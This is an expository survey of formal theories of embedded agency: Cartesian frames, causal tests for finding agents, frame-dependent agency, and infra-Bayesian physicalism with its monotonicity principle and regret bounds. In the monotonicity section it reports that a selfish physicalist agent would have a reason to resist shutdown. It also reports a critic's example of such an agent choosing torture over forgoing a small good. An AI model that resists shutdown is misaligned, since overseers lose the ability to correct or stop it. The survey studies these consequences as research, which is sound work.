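A property is a set of worlds, so "the person has an umbrella" is {ur, us}. An agent can ensure a property if some row lies entirely inside the set, and prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. It controls the property if it can do both. The person controls having an umbrella, because the top row ensures it and the bottom row prevents it. They can ensure "umbrella or rain" but cannot prevent it, since leaving the umbrella at home does not stop the rain. They can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

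An agent observes a property S if it can make its choice depend on S. That is, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that leads to the same world as a₀ whenever S holds and the same world as a₁ whenever S does not hold. The person in the table does not observe rain, because the table has no row with the entries ur and ns, which would represent taking the umbrella only in rain.

If the person looks out of the window first, the table has two more rows.

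| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | ur | us |
| Leave it | nr | ns |
| Take it only in rain | ur | ns |
| Take it only in sun | nr | us |

Now, for any two rows, some row has the same outcome as the first in rain and the second in sun, so the person can observe whether it is raining. The frame contains no sensor or signal, and this ability comes only from having more options. The new rows also let the person control whether the umbrella matches the weather.

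Garrabrant proves that if the environment has at least one option, no agent can both control and observe the same property.

1. Pick any column. The agent can prevent S, so some row a₀ has a world outside S in that column. It can also ensure S, so some row a₁ has a world inside S there.
2. Because the agent observes S, it has a row that copies a₀ if S holds and a₁ if it does not.
3. If this row's world in the chosen column is inside S, it must equal a₀'s world, which is outside. If it is outside S, it must equal a₁'s world, which is inside. Both cases are contradictions.

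Gupta (2024) similarly suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the split between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control of its environment. In a frame, someone who learned to make rain at will would control rain and no longer observe it.

The definitions sometimes depart from ordinary usage. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the person is born, so every row has the same entry, m, in that column. The person can still ensure "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella", but no longer controls anything, because any property they can ensure must include m and any property they can prevent must exclude it. They also count as observing the meteor, because all their options lead to the same world in that column, so any rule about what to do there holds trivially.

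### Several frames for one world

The same four worlds fit many frames. In this table, "nothing" leaves out properties that hold in all four worlds or in none.

| What counts as the agent | Rows and columns | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who does not look outside | 2 by 2 | The umbrella | Nothing |
| A person who looks outside first | 4 by 2 | The umbrella, and whether it matches the weather | Rain |
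| The weather | 2 by 2 | Rain | Nothing |
| The first person and the weather together | 4 by 1 | Everything | Nothing |
| A powerless bystander | 1 by 4 | Nothing | Everything |

Swapping the rows and columns of the first person's frame gives the frame for the weather. The mathematics is the same for agent and environment, so any environment can be treated as the agent.

Frames can also differ in how much detail their worlds record. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of Amy's lunch. One set of worlds records only whether she eats a sandwich or spaghetti, and a finer set also records the color of her socks. Deleting the sock color from every entry turns a frame over the finer worlds into a frame over the coarser ones.

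Whether an agent observes anything can depend on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose the worlds also record which of the four plans the person with the window adopted. To observe rain, the person would need a row containing both "umbrella, rain, planned to take it" and "no umbrella, sun, planned to leave it". But each row now contains only one plan, so no such row exists and the person does not observe rain. An embedded agent's plans always leave some physical trace, such as heat or a change in memory, so it may observe things only in descriptions coarse enough to omit those traces.

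Because worlds can record heat, a frame can represent the Heating Up game. Each row is a program, and each entry records the program's action, its heat and the prizes. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows as the same option only if they lead to the same world in every column, so a hot program and a cool one stay distinct even if both take a single prize. But the theorist has to supply the rows. Including a program that cracks the box without overheating assumes that the agent's hardware can run it, and whether it can is part of the problem the game poses.

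Garrabrant compares agents in different frames using a translation called a morphism. It maps each option of the first agent to an option of the second, and each option of the second environment back to an option of the first. Given an option of the first agent and one of the second environment, translating either one must give the same world. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver can take a seaside road, worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or a highway worth 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. There is a morphism from her old frame to the new one, because each old option has a counterpart, but none in the other direction, because the old table has no row of sixes. The driver with three roads is therefore strictly more capable than the driver with two.

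*Subagents of Cartesian Frames* uses morphisms to define when one agent is part of another. Roughly, each option of the smaller agent's environment must appear in some morphism to the larger agent's frame. The person without the window is a subagent of the person and weather together. In rain, the person's options lead to ur and nr, and the combined agent has an option for each, as it does for the outcomes in sun. The definition also covers a sales department inside a corporation. A person who has promised always to take the umbrella is a subagent of the same person before the promise. The standard model, with one agent and one environment, cannot express these relationships.

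### Finding agents by experiment

A Cartesian frame assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead ask which parts of a system are agents. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

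To make this precise, they draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. They then pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. When a situation repeats many times, an ordinary variable describes what happens on one occasion, while its mechanism is the rule that holds on all of them. For example, moving a mouse's cheese once changes an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt, but moving it every time changes the mechanism, which the mouse can learn about.

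Their example puts a mouse on the middle of three squares.

- D is the mouse's choice to go left or right.
- X is where it ends up. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise.
- U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9.

The graph is D → X → U, and the mechanisms are p, q and the mouse's decision rule. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7. The table shows how a mouse that wants cheese would respond to changes in the mechanisms.

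| Experiment | Chance of cheese, left | Chance of cheese, right | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 0.3 | 0.7 | Goes right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.3 | Switches to left |
| Ice usually reverses the move (p = 0.25) | 0.7 | 0.3 | Switches to left |
| A coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ignores changes in p |
| A coin toss decides where the mouse ends up | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ignores changes in q |

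The decision rule responds to both p and q, but for different reasons. The mouse ignores the ice once its position no longer affects the cheese, so it cares about position only as a means of getting the cheese. Its response to q also disappears once its choice has no effect, so it was responding because of what its choice could achieve. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the mechanism of U to the decision rule and call it terminal, which means that the response survives when U no longer affects anything else but disappears when D no longer affects anything else.

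The full procedure has three stages:

1. Change one variable while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draw an arrow if the remaining variable responds. The mouse's graph has six variables, including mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs to test.
2. Cut variables off from their effects, as in the last two rows of the table, to find the terminal arrows.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

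### What the procedure guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies every decision, utility and agent correctly under five assumptions. In outline:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group of their own, and every such group includes at least one of each.
2. After any experiment, every agent makes the best decision in every situation, given what the others do.
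3. An agent that is indifferent between several decision rules always picks the same one.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem shows that if a system's agents are perfectly rational, the procedure finds them. It doesn't cover real mice, which adapt slowly and imperfectly. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds any decision that responds to the available experiments, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

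The paper gives two cases that violate the first assumption. If a robot and a human share one utility, the procedure merges them into a single agent. The procedure also misses an agent whose choice affects its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether it includes the process that created it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would work as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system is an agent during training, but the trained policy usually is not, because it no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues admit this is inconvenient but consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness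 from whatever created them.

The result is less clear for a trained network that adapts without changing its parameters, such as the prisoner's dilemma player that worked out its opponent's strategy during a game. The player passes the test if the graph covers only a late round, because its rule for that round changes with the opponent, but it fails if the graph covers the whole game, because it follows one fixed rule throughout.

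The choice of variables matters in simpler cases too. The procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility if an experimenter leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph, and as a decision if the experimenter leaves out the mouse's choice. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and offer advice on choosing variables, such as including only those that someone can measure and change, but they have no procedure for making the choice. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, add that experimenters must decide by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the test gives only a yes or a no.

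### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They adapt four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to pursue them. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

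The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person's stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of a learning program could similarly enclose the whole neural network and the random number generator, or only the network's last few layers, and the program's optimal policy can differ between the two. Abel and colleagues rely on a finding by Kenton and colleagues that the source of actions depends on the choice of variables.

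Goals are hard to infer from behavior because the same behavior fits too many of them. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. If the reward is always zero, every behavior is optimal. To rule out such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed policy's outputs vary with its inputs, but the rule that produces them never changes.

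Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. Their examples support the claim that judgments about agency depend on choices, but not the stronger claim that those choices are arbitrary. Velocity also depends on a reference frame, yet physicists have rules for converting a measurement from one frame to another. Nobody has such rules for agency in general. Morphisms between Cartesian frames provide part of such a conversion, but they relate what agents can do and leave out what agents want.

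### Three models across one boundary

Even after fixing the boundary, a theorist can model three different things. Baltieri and colleagues construct a minimal predictive model of each by grouping histories that lead to the same predictions.

- The environment model groups histories that give the same forecasts of observations for every possible sequence of future actions.
- The agent model groups histories after which the agent would act in the same way for every possible sequence of future observations.
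- The joint model groups histories that give the same forecasts of what the agent and environment will actually do together.

In the example of a hidden bit and a simple controller, the environment model has infinitely many states, while the joint model has five. The agent model is also finite, because the controller's future actions depend only on where it is in its cycle of resetting the bit and leaving it alone. In general, there is no simple way to build the joint model from the states of the agent and environment models.

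Baltieri and colleagues prove a closer connection for a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions the agent might actually take. For any other action, it returns a special symbol and moves to a dead-end state. The joint model completely determines this restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. In the example, the joint model has five states and the restricted model has six, including the dead end.

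The calculation uses the same division as joint AIXI. For an action the agent never takes, it would divide zero by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem, so it returns the special symbol instead.

Baltieri and colleagues also recommend that researchers who look for beliefs inside trained networks first specify whether they are looking for a model of the environment, of the network's own behavior, or of the two together. The paper keeps the actions and observations fixed throughout, so it does not address where the boundary between agent and environment should go.

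### Does anything count as an agent?

Theorists who may choose the boundary, the variables and the goals may seem able to call anything an agent. For example, they can treat the weather as an agent by swapping the rows and columns of a table, or a rock as one by assigning it the goal of rolling downhill.

This is a fair objection to Cartesian frames as a definition of agency, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer them as one. The frame for the weather describes what the weather could bring about if it could choose, without implying that it can choose. A frame for a rock would normally have one row, so the rock would control nothing, but a theorist could add a second row and the frame would still be mathematically valid.

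The causal test is stricter, because experiments determine the result once someone has chosen the variables. The rock in the pipe fails the test however useful it is. Kenton and colleagues also show that some descriptions of a system are wrong. In actor-critic learning, a program has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts their rewards. A detailed graph contains two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A coarser graph contains one agent that seeks reward. Both graphs are accurate, but a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

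Another reply is to measure agency by degrees. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps to predict what it does. MacDermott and colleagues use this idea to measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best forecast based on the goal of getting cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

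The score is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect, but it can be high for a goal invented to fit the behavior. A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese and the full 0.69 for the goal of being on the right. MacDermott and colleagues also define the measure for a class of possible goals, but the result then depends on which goals are in the class.

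*Agents and Devices* (2018) defines agency relative to an observer, by calculating the probability that a system is an agent from that observer's point of view. Kenton and colleagues object that this approach uses only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

Other researchers accept that a system can be an agent in many ways at once. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) counts a system as an agent if its internal changes are consistent with rational beliefs and goals for some decision problem. It does not say how to separate the system from the rest of the universe, the problem Soares raised about locating an agent in a world. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that such interpretations are rarely unique, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished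 in principle.

The replies only partly answer the objection. A researcher who wants to predict a system can compare frames by how accurate their predictions are, and it doesn't matter if several work. A safety inspector who has to decide whether a network contains an agent has a harder task, because they could miss one by choosing the wrong variables.

### How an agent would choose

Garrabrant and colleagues describe acts and leave evaluating them to decision theory. A frame therefore has no probabilities for its columns and no rule for revising the table as the agent learns. Adding utilities and probabilities would not settle which act to choose, because the better act can depend on which frame is used. The twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, can be modeled by at least two frames. If the agent is one twin, the frame is the payoff table used earlier, and defecting is better in both columns.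 If the agent is the procedure that both twins run, the environment has only one option, and cooperating is better.

| Option for the shared procedure | Payoff to each twin |
|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 |
| Defect | 1 |

Cartesian frames allow two descriptions of an agent and its exact copy. One frame includes worlds in which the copies choose differently, while the other gives the agent control over both bodies. The dispute between causal and evidential reasoning therefore becomes a dispute about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment.

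Frames also take as given what a deterministic agent could have done, since a theorist who writes down several rows has already decided which options the agent had. Soares wanted a theory of embedded agents to explain this.

The causal test identifies agents by experiment, but only an outside observer who can change every mechanism can use it. It assumes that the agents learn about each change and respond optimally, but does not describe how. An agent could not easily use the test to find itself in its own world, because many of the experiments hold the agent's decision rule fixed.

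## Goals defined over computations: infra-Bayesian physicalism

Cartesian frames and the causal test describe agents from the outside. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) defines an agent that looks for itself inside its own model of the world. The paper addresses naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a universe that contains the learner. The agent's hypotheses describe physics and mathematics without giving its sensors a special place, and its goals concern which computations the world runs. The proposal builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which beliefs need not describe the whole world.

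### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An embedded agent's exact hypotheses leave out the true world, which is larger than the agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent in this position may fail to learn even the parts it could have modeled. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy illustrates this with a sequence of bits in which the agent can model only the even-numbered ones. Suppose even bits are 1 60% of the time, odd bits are 1 half the time, and the agent has two hypotheses:

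- Hypothesis A gives a 1 a probability of 60% on even bits and 90% on odd bits.
- Hypothesis B gives a 1 a probability of 50% on every bit.

A is right about the even bits, but its errors on the odd bits outweigh this advantage. Bayes' rule moves almost all the weight to B, so the agent never learns the rule for even bits.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can constrain the even bits and leave the odd ones unconstrained. It is a set of probability distributions. In this example, the set contains every distribution under which each even bit is 1 with probability 60%, regardless of the earlier bits. The set must be closed and convex, meaning it includes its limit points and every mixture of its members. The agent scores each action by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and chooses the action with the highest score. It acts as though an adversary, whom researchers call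 Murphy, picked the distribution.

For example, suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. It can take a sure payment of 4, or bet on either side and receive 10 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

| Action | Expected payoff if heads has probability 0.5 | Worst case between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 5 | 3 |
| Bet on tails | 5 | 3 |
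| Take the sure payment | 4 | 4 |

An agent that assumes a probability of 0.5 bets, while the infra-Bayesian agent takes the payment. No single probability explains this choice, because refusing to bet on heads requires a probability of heads below 0.4 and refusing to bet on tails requires one above 0.6. If the infra-Bayesian agent can secretly toss a fair coin of its own to pick a side, it wins half the time whatever the first coin does, and its worst-case expected payoff rises to 5.

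If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect at least the worst-case value. Averaging over the set would reduce it to a single distribution, as in ordinary Bayesian belief, and lose this guarantee.

Decision theorists and economists had long used such sets. Kosoy and Appel combined them with reinforcement learning theory and a rule for updating beliefs. An equivalent rule already existed. The resulting theory also covers Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor may simulate the agent, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe the predictor exactly. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents do roughly what functional decision theory recommends in this problem.

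### The cost of describing the world from one point of view

Infra-Bayesian agents can still be dualistic, meaning that their hypotheses are about their own actions and percepts. The laws of physics describe particles or fields, so a hypothesis of this kind also needs bridge rules, which translate these into percepts such as the pixels of the agent's camera. Kosoy and Appel expect the bridge rules to take more bits to describe than the laws themselves.

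This distorts the agent's idea of simplicity. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. The agent must consider the hypothesis that the usual laws hold until every pixel goes black, after which a constant of nature changes. This exception takes only a few more bits to describe in terms of pixels, but it is far more complicated in terms of physics, because the laws would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe. A dualistic agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot count the theory of evolution's explanation of that existence as evidence for the theory.

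Kosoy and Appel argue that complexity can hinder practical learners much more than it hinders a Solomonoff-style predictor, which might learn a thousand-bit bridge rule after a modest number of errors. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right 20-bit password may need about a million attempts.

### The bridge transform

A physicalist hypothesis concerns two things at once:

- A computational universe y, which assigns an output to every program on a list. One such universe gives 63 as the result of 7 × 9, and another gives 42.
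- A physical state x, which can cover the whole history of the world. Each hypothesis may use its own kind of state, such as particles or fields.

The hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs of y and x, and it can link the two. If a computer calculates 7 × 9, for example, the number on its screen depends on the number that y assigns to that product.

The bridge transform uses these links to determine which programs the world runs. It adds a third item, the set α of computational universes that the physical state leaves open. The world runs a program if all the universes in α agree on its output; otherwise, the program is not running, or not fully. According to Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a world could leave 7 × 9 open only if nobody in it could enter 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arrange 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

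The transform accepts a distribution over triples (y, α, x) if it passes two tests:

1. It gives probability only to triples in which y belongs to α.
2. Take any function s that turns computational universes into others. Replace each y with s(y), discard the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then delete α from the rest. The result must belong to the original hypothesis.

The second test requires that changing a mathematical fact the world leaves open does not produce anything the hypothesis excludes. Discarding triples can leave a total probability below one, so Kosoy and Appel allow such incomplete distributions in their sets.

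### One program and a lamp

Consider a world with one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp. The agent has no idea what the program outputs, so its hypothesis allows any probability for each output. But it knows that the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if the output is 0.

1. Take the possibility that the output is 1, the lamp is on, and the world leaves both outputs open.
2. Change the output to 0. The world leaves 0 open, so the triple survives the second test and becomes "output 0, lamp on".
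3. The hypothesis excludes this combination, so the transform rejects the possibility.
4. Now suppose instead that the world leaves only output 1 open. Changing the output to 0 gives a triple that the test discards, so no conflict arises. The transform accepts this possibility, in which the world runs the program.

If the lamp stays on regardless of the output, the third step no longer applies, because the hypothesis allows "output 0, lamp on". In that case, the program may not be running.

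| Lamp | Chance it is on, output 0 | Chance it is on, output 1 | Highest probability that the program is not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the output unreliably | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ignores the output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row comes from the overlap between the two distributions. Under both outputs, "on" and "off" each have a probability of at least 0.2, and these minimums add up to 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that the answer for one program with two outputs is always this overlap, which equals one minus the total variation distance between the distributions.

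The example also shows why the method needs imprecise beliefs. If the agent were certain that the output is 1, changing it to 0 would always conflict with the hypothesis. The transform would then count the program as running even if the output had no effect on the lamp. In the comments on the article, Kosoy compares this to asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, which would always get the answer yes.

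### How the agent finds itself

The agent knows its own source code, which takes a history as input and returns an action. It exists in a world and has a certain experience if the world runs this code on the corresponding history. For example, to check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines that its code outputs "lift the left hand" when given a red room as input, and then that it outputs "lift the right hand" instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world runs the code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the experience.

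No bridge rule is needed, because the search works the same way in every hypothesis. The number of copies makes no difference, and Kosoy doubts that this number is even well defined, since a computer that performs every step twice to catch errors could count as one copy or two.

For each policy, the agent considers only the possibilities in which its code outputs what the policy prescribes, and calculates the worst-case loss (the negative of utility). It then picks the policy that minimizes this loss. This rule applies only to histories the agent has lived through, meaning that the world also runs its code on every earlier part of the history. Otherwise, the agent would have to account for simulations of itself with false memories, and it could not trust its memory enough to learn. The restriction excludes the forged memories that Orseau and Ring studied, but does not show how to detect them.

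The Heating Up game fits this framework only partly. The physical state can include heat, and a hypothesis can link heat to the agent's outputs. But the agent compares policies while its source code stays fixed, so it cannot choose between two programs that have the same policy but produce different amounts of heat.

### Utility over computations

The agent's loss depends only on y and α, that is, on which computations the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent might want the world to run its own code on the experience of a warm bath. A less selfish one might care about programs that represent other people. Because every hypothesis uses the same list of programs, the goal keeps its meaning when the agent changes its theory of physics. This is how Kosoy and Appel respond to the problem of ontology identification.

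To define a goal about diamonds, a designer chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a meaning. A history with many diamonds counts as real if the world runs the computation that simulates that history under the theory. The theory need not be true. Kosoy and Appel work out the details for cellular automata such as the Game of Life and leave theories that involve chance as an open problem.

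A robot with a goal of this kind would gain nothing by taping a photograph of a tidy room over its camera. But Kosoy accepts that such an agent would value a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself, so a detailed simulation of a tidy room would be as good as a real one. She told Filan that people may find this objectionable or liberating. It is a serious problem for a designer who wants actual diamonds, because the agent could run a simulation full of them instead.

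### The monotonicity principle

In the lamp example, the fourth step works for every lamp, including the one that ignores the program. The transform can therefore show that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason for this is that a more detailed description of the world might reveal small features that depend on further computations, just as a description in terms of atoms includes details that one in terms of tennis balls leaves out.

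The agent prepares for the worst case and can never rule out that a given program is running unnoticed, so it cannot act on a preference that the program not run. This restriction is called the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never counts as worse. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Suppose this agent would rather not exist than see the green room.

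| Experiences the world is known to run | Loss the designer wrote down | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red only | 0 | 0.7 |
| Green only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last column gives the largest loss that could result if further experiences were running too. The agent now has no reason to prefer nonexistence to the green room.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore always the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself never make an outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about.

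### The objection and the replies

People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates the objection with an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes that places it has not observed, such as the inside of quarks, already contain countless copies of this torture, so one more adds almost nothing to the harm. It does not assume that they contain copies of the ice cream, since that would be good, so it chooses the torture. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams.

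The argument assumes that each further copy of an event matters less, but it does not need physicalism. Kosoy replied in the comments that it also requires beliefs under which any computation might be running somewhere. Her framework has such beliefs because they behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that this matters for learning but does not know whether it is necessary.

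Kosoy and Appel had already listed four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists.
2. Something is wrong with the formalism.
3. No agent can be certain that death is the end. A wish to die could then reflect a belief in something better afterward.
4. The principle is right, and people should accept its consequences.

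They also considered an AI that adopts a person's goals but has to obey the principle. They argue that it would usually do nearly what the person wants, because running bad computations uses up opportunities to run good ones. It could go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and a future even worse. The critic rejects this defense. Kosoy also suggested an AI that treats its user, but not itself, as having a privileged point of view. Its loss could then depend on the user's experiences without obeying the principle, but the AI would need bridge rules to locate the user.

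### A version without monotonicity

Kosoy later found a way to remove the principle, using a new transform that Ogren presents and calls conservative. It starts from the possibilities that the old transform accepts and keeps those in which the world leaves as much open as possible. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. If the lamp ignores the program, then under the new transform the program is not running, so an agent can prefer worlds without it. A hypothesis still cannot treat it as certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless the world computes it somewhere.

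The revised, conservative transform gives up one motivation for the original, the principle that learning more should not introduce a possibility the agent had excluded. Suppose a world has only one physical state, and the agent knows nothing about a program's output. Under the conservative transform, the agent concludes that the program is not running. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to output 1, it concludes that the program is running. The original transform avoids this because it doesn't exclude that possibility at the start. Kosoy still thinks the principle reflects a limit on learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one is not.

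### What has been proved

Most results about the physicalist version concern its definitions. Kosoy and Appel prove that the original transform always exists and that a more precise hypothesis gives a more precise result. They also show that if the agent and environment are separate, a selfish physicalist agent gives each policy the same loss as a dualistic infra-Bayesian agent would. The losses can differ if the environment simulates the agent in situations that never arise, as a predictor might, because the physicalist agent counts the simulations as experiences. For the revised version, Ogren proves that mixtures and intersections of valid hypotheses are also valid.

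*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the transform to quantum mechanics. It takes the probabilities for each measurable quantity from the Born rule and leaves the correlations between quantities unspecified. It then works out which copies of the agent the universe runs, where the copies differ in their observations. The result resembles the many-worlds interpretation.

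The learning guarantees cover only the imprecise beliefs. Most of them concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the outcome. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave each arm a set of distributions, from which an adversary picks one in every round. The learner does not know the sets at first. Its regret after T rounds is

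R = T · V* − the expected total reward,

where V* is the best reward per round that a learner who knew the sets could guarantee. If V* is 4 and the learner expects to collect 39,500 in 10,000 rounds, its regret is 500. Kosoy proved an upper bound on regret that grows as √T for a broad class of these problems. Four times as many rounds then only double the bound, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

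*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) improved this bound and extended the theory to reinforcement learning in short episodes with a limited number of states. In that setting, the bound grows as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work. The paper also characterized the sets of hypotheses for which regret can grow more slowly than T raised to some power below 1. It measures regret against V* because, in some of these problems, regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length. The paper's algorithm may take too long to run.

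In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* presented a polynomial-time learner with regret of about √T, the best possible growth up to logarithmic factors. It works for a special case in which each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. Several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so it seems close to the limit of what is practical.

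A simpler learner in the same paper, whose regret grows as T^(2/3), illustrates learning with partial hypotheses. It starts with a small set of average outcomes it considers possible and enlarges the set when its observations fall outside it. It plays the arm with the best worst case in the current set. Early sets are too small, so the learner is optimistic at first and tries arms that look promising. It never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary does not use, which is the advantage over ordinary Bayesian learning in the example with even and odd bits.

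*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a first implementation for simple decision problems in which the state doesn't change, including Newcomb's problem. The implementation had lower worst-case regret than standard methods. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism explains what an agent should do when one irreversible action could ruin everything, as in Hutter's pair of environments.

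Nobody has proved a comparable regret bound for a physicalist agent, and Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Proving such a bound first requires a suitable definition of regret. Kosoy has sketched one for an agent that learns about mathematics by running programs on a simulator. To make learning possible, the definition ignores the side effects of running the programs, such as heat.
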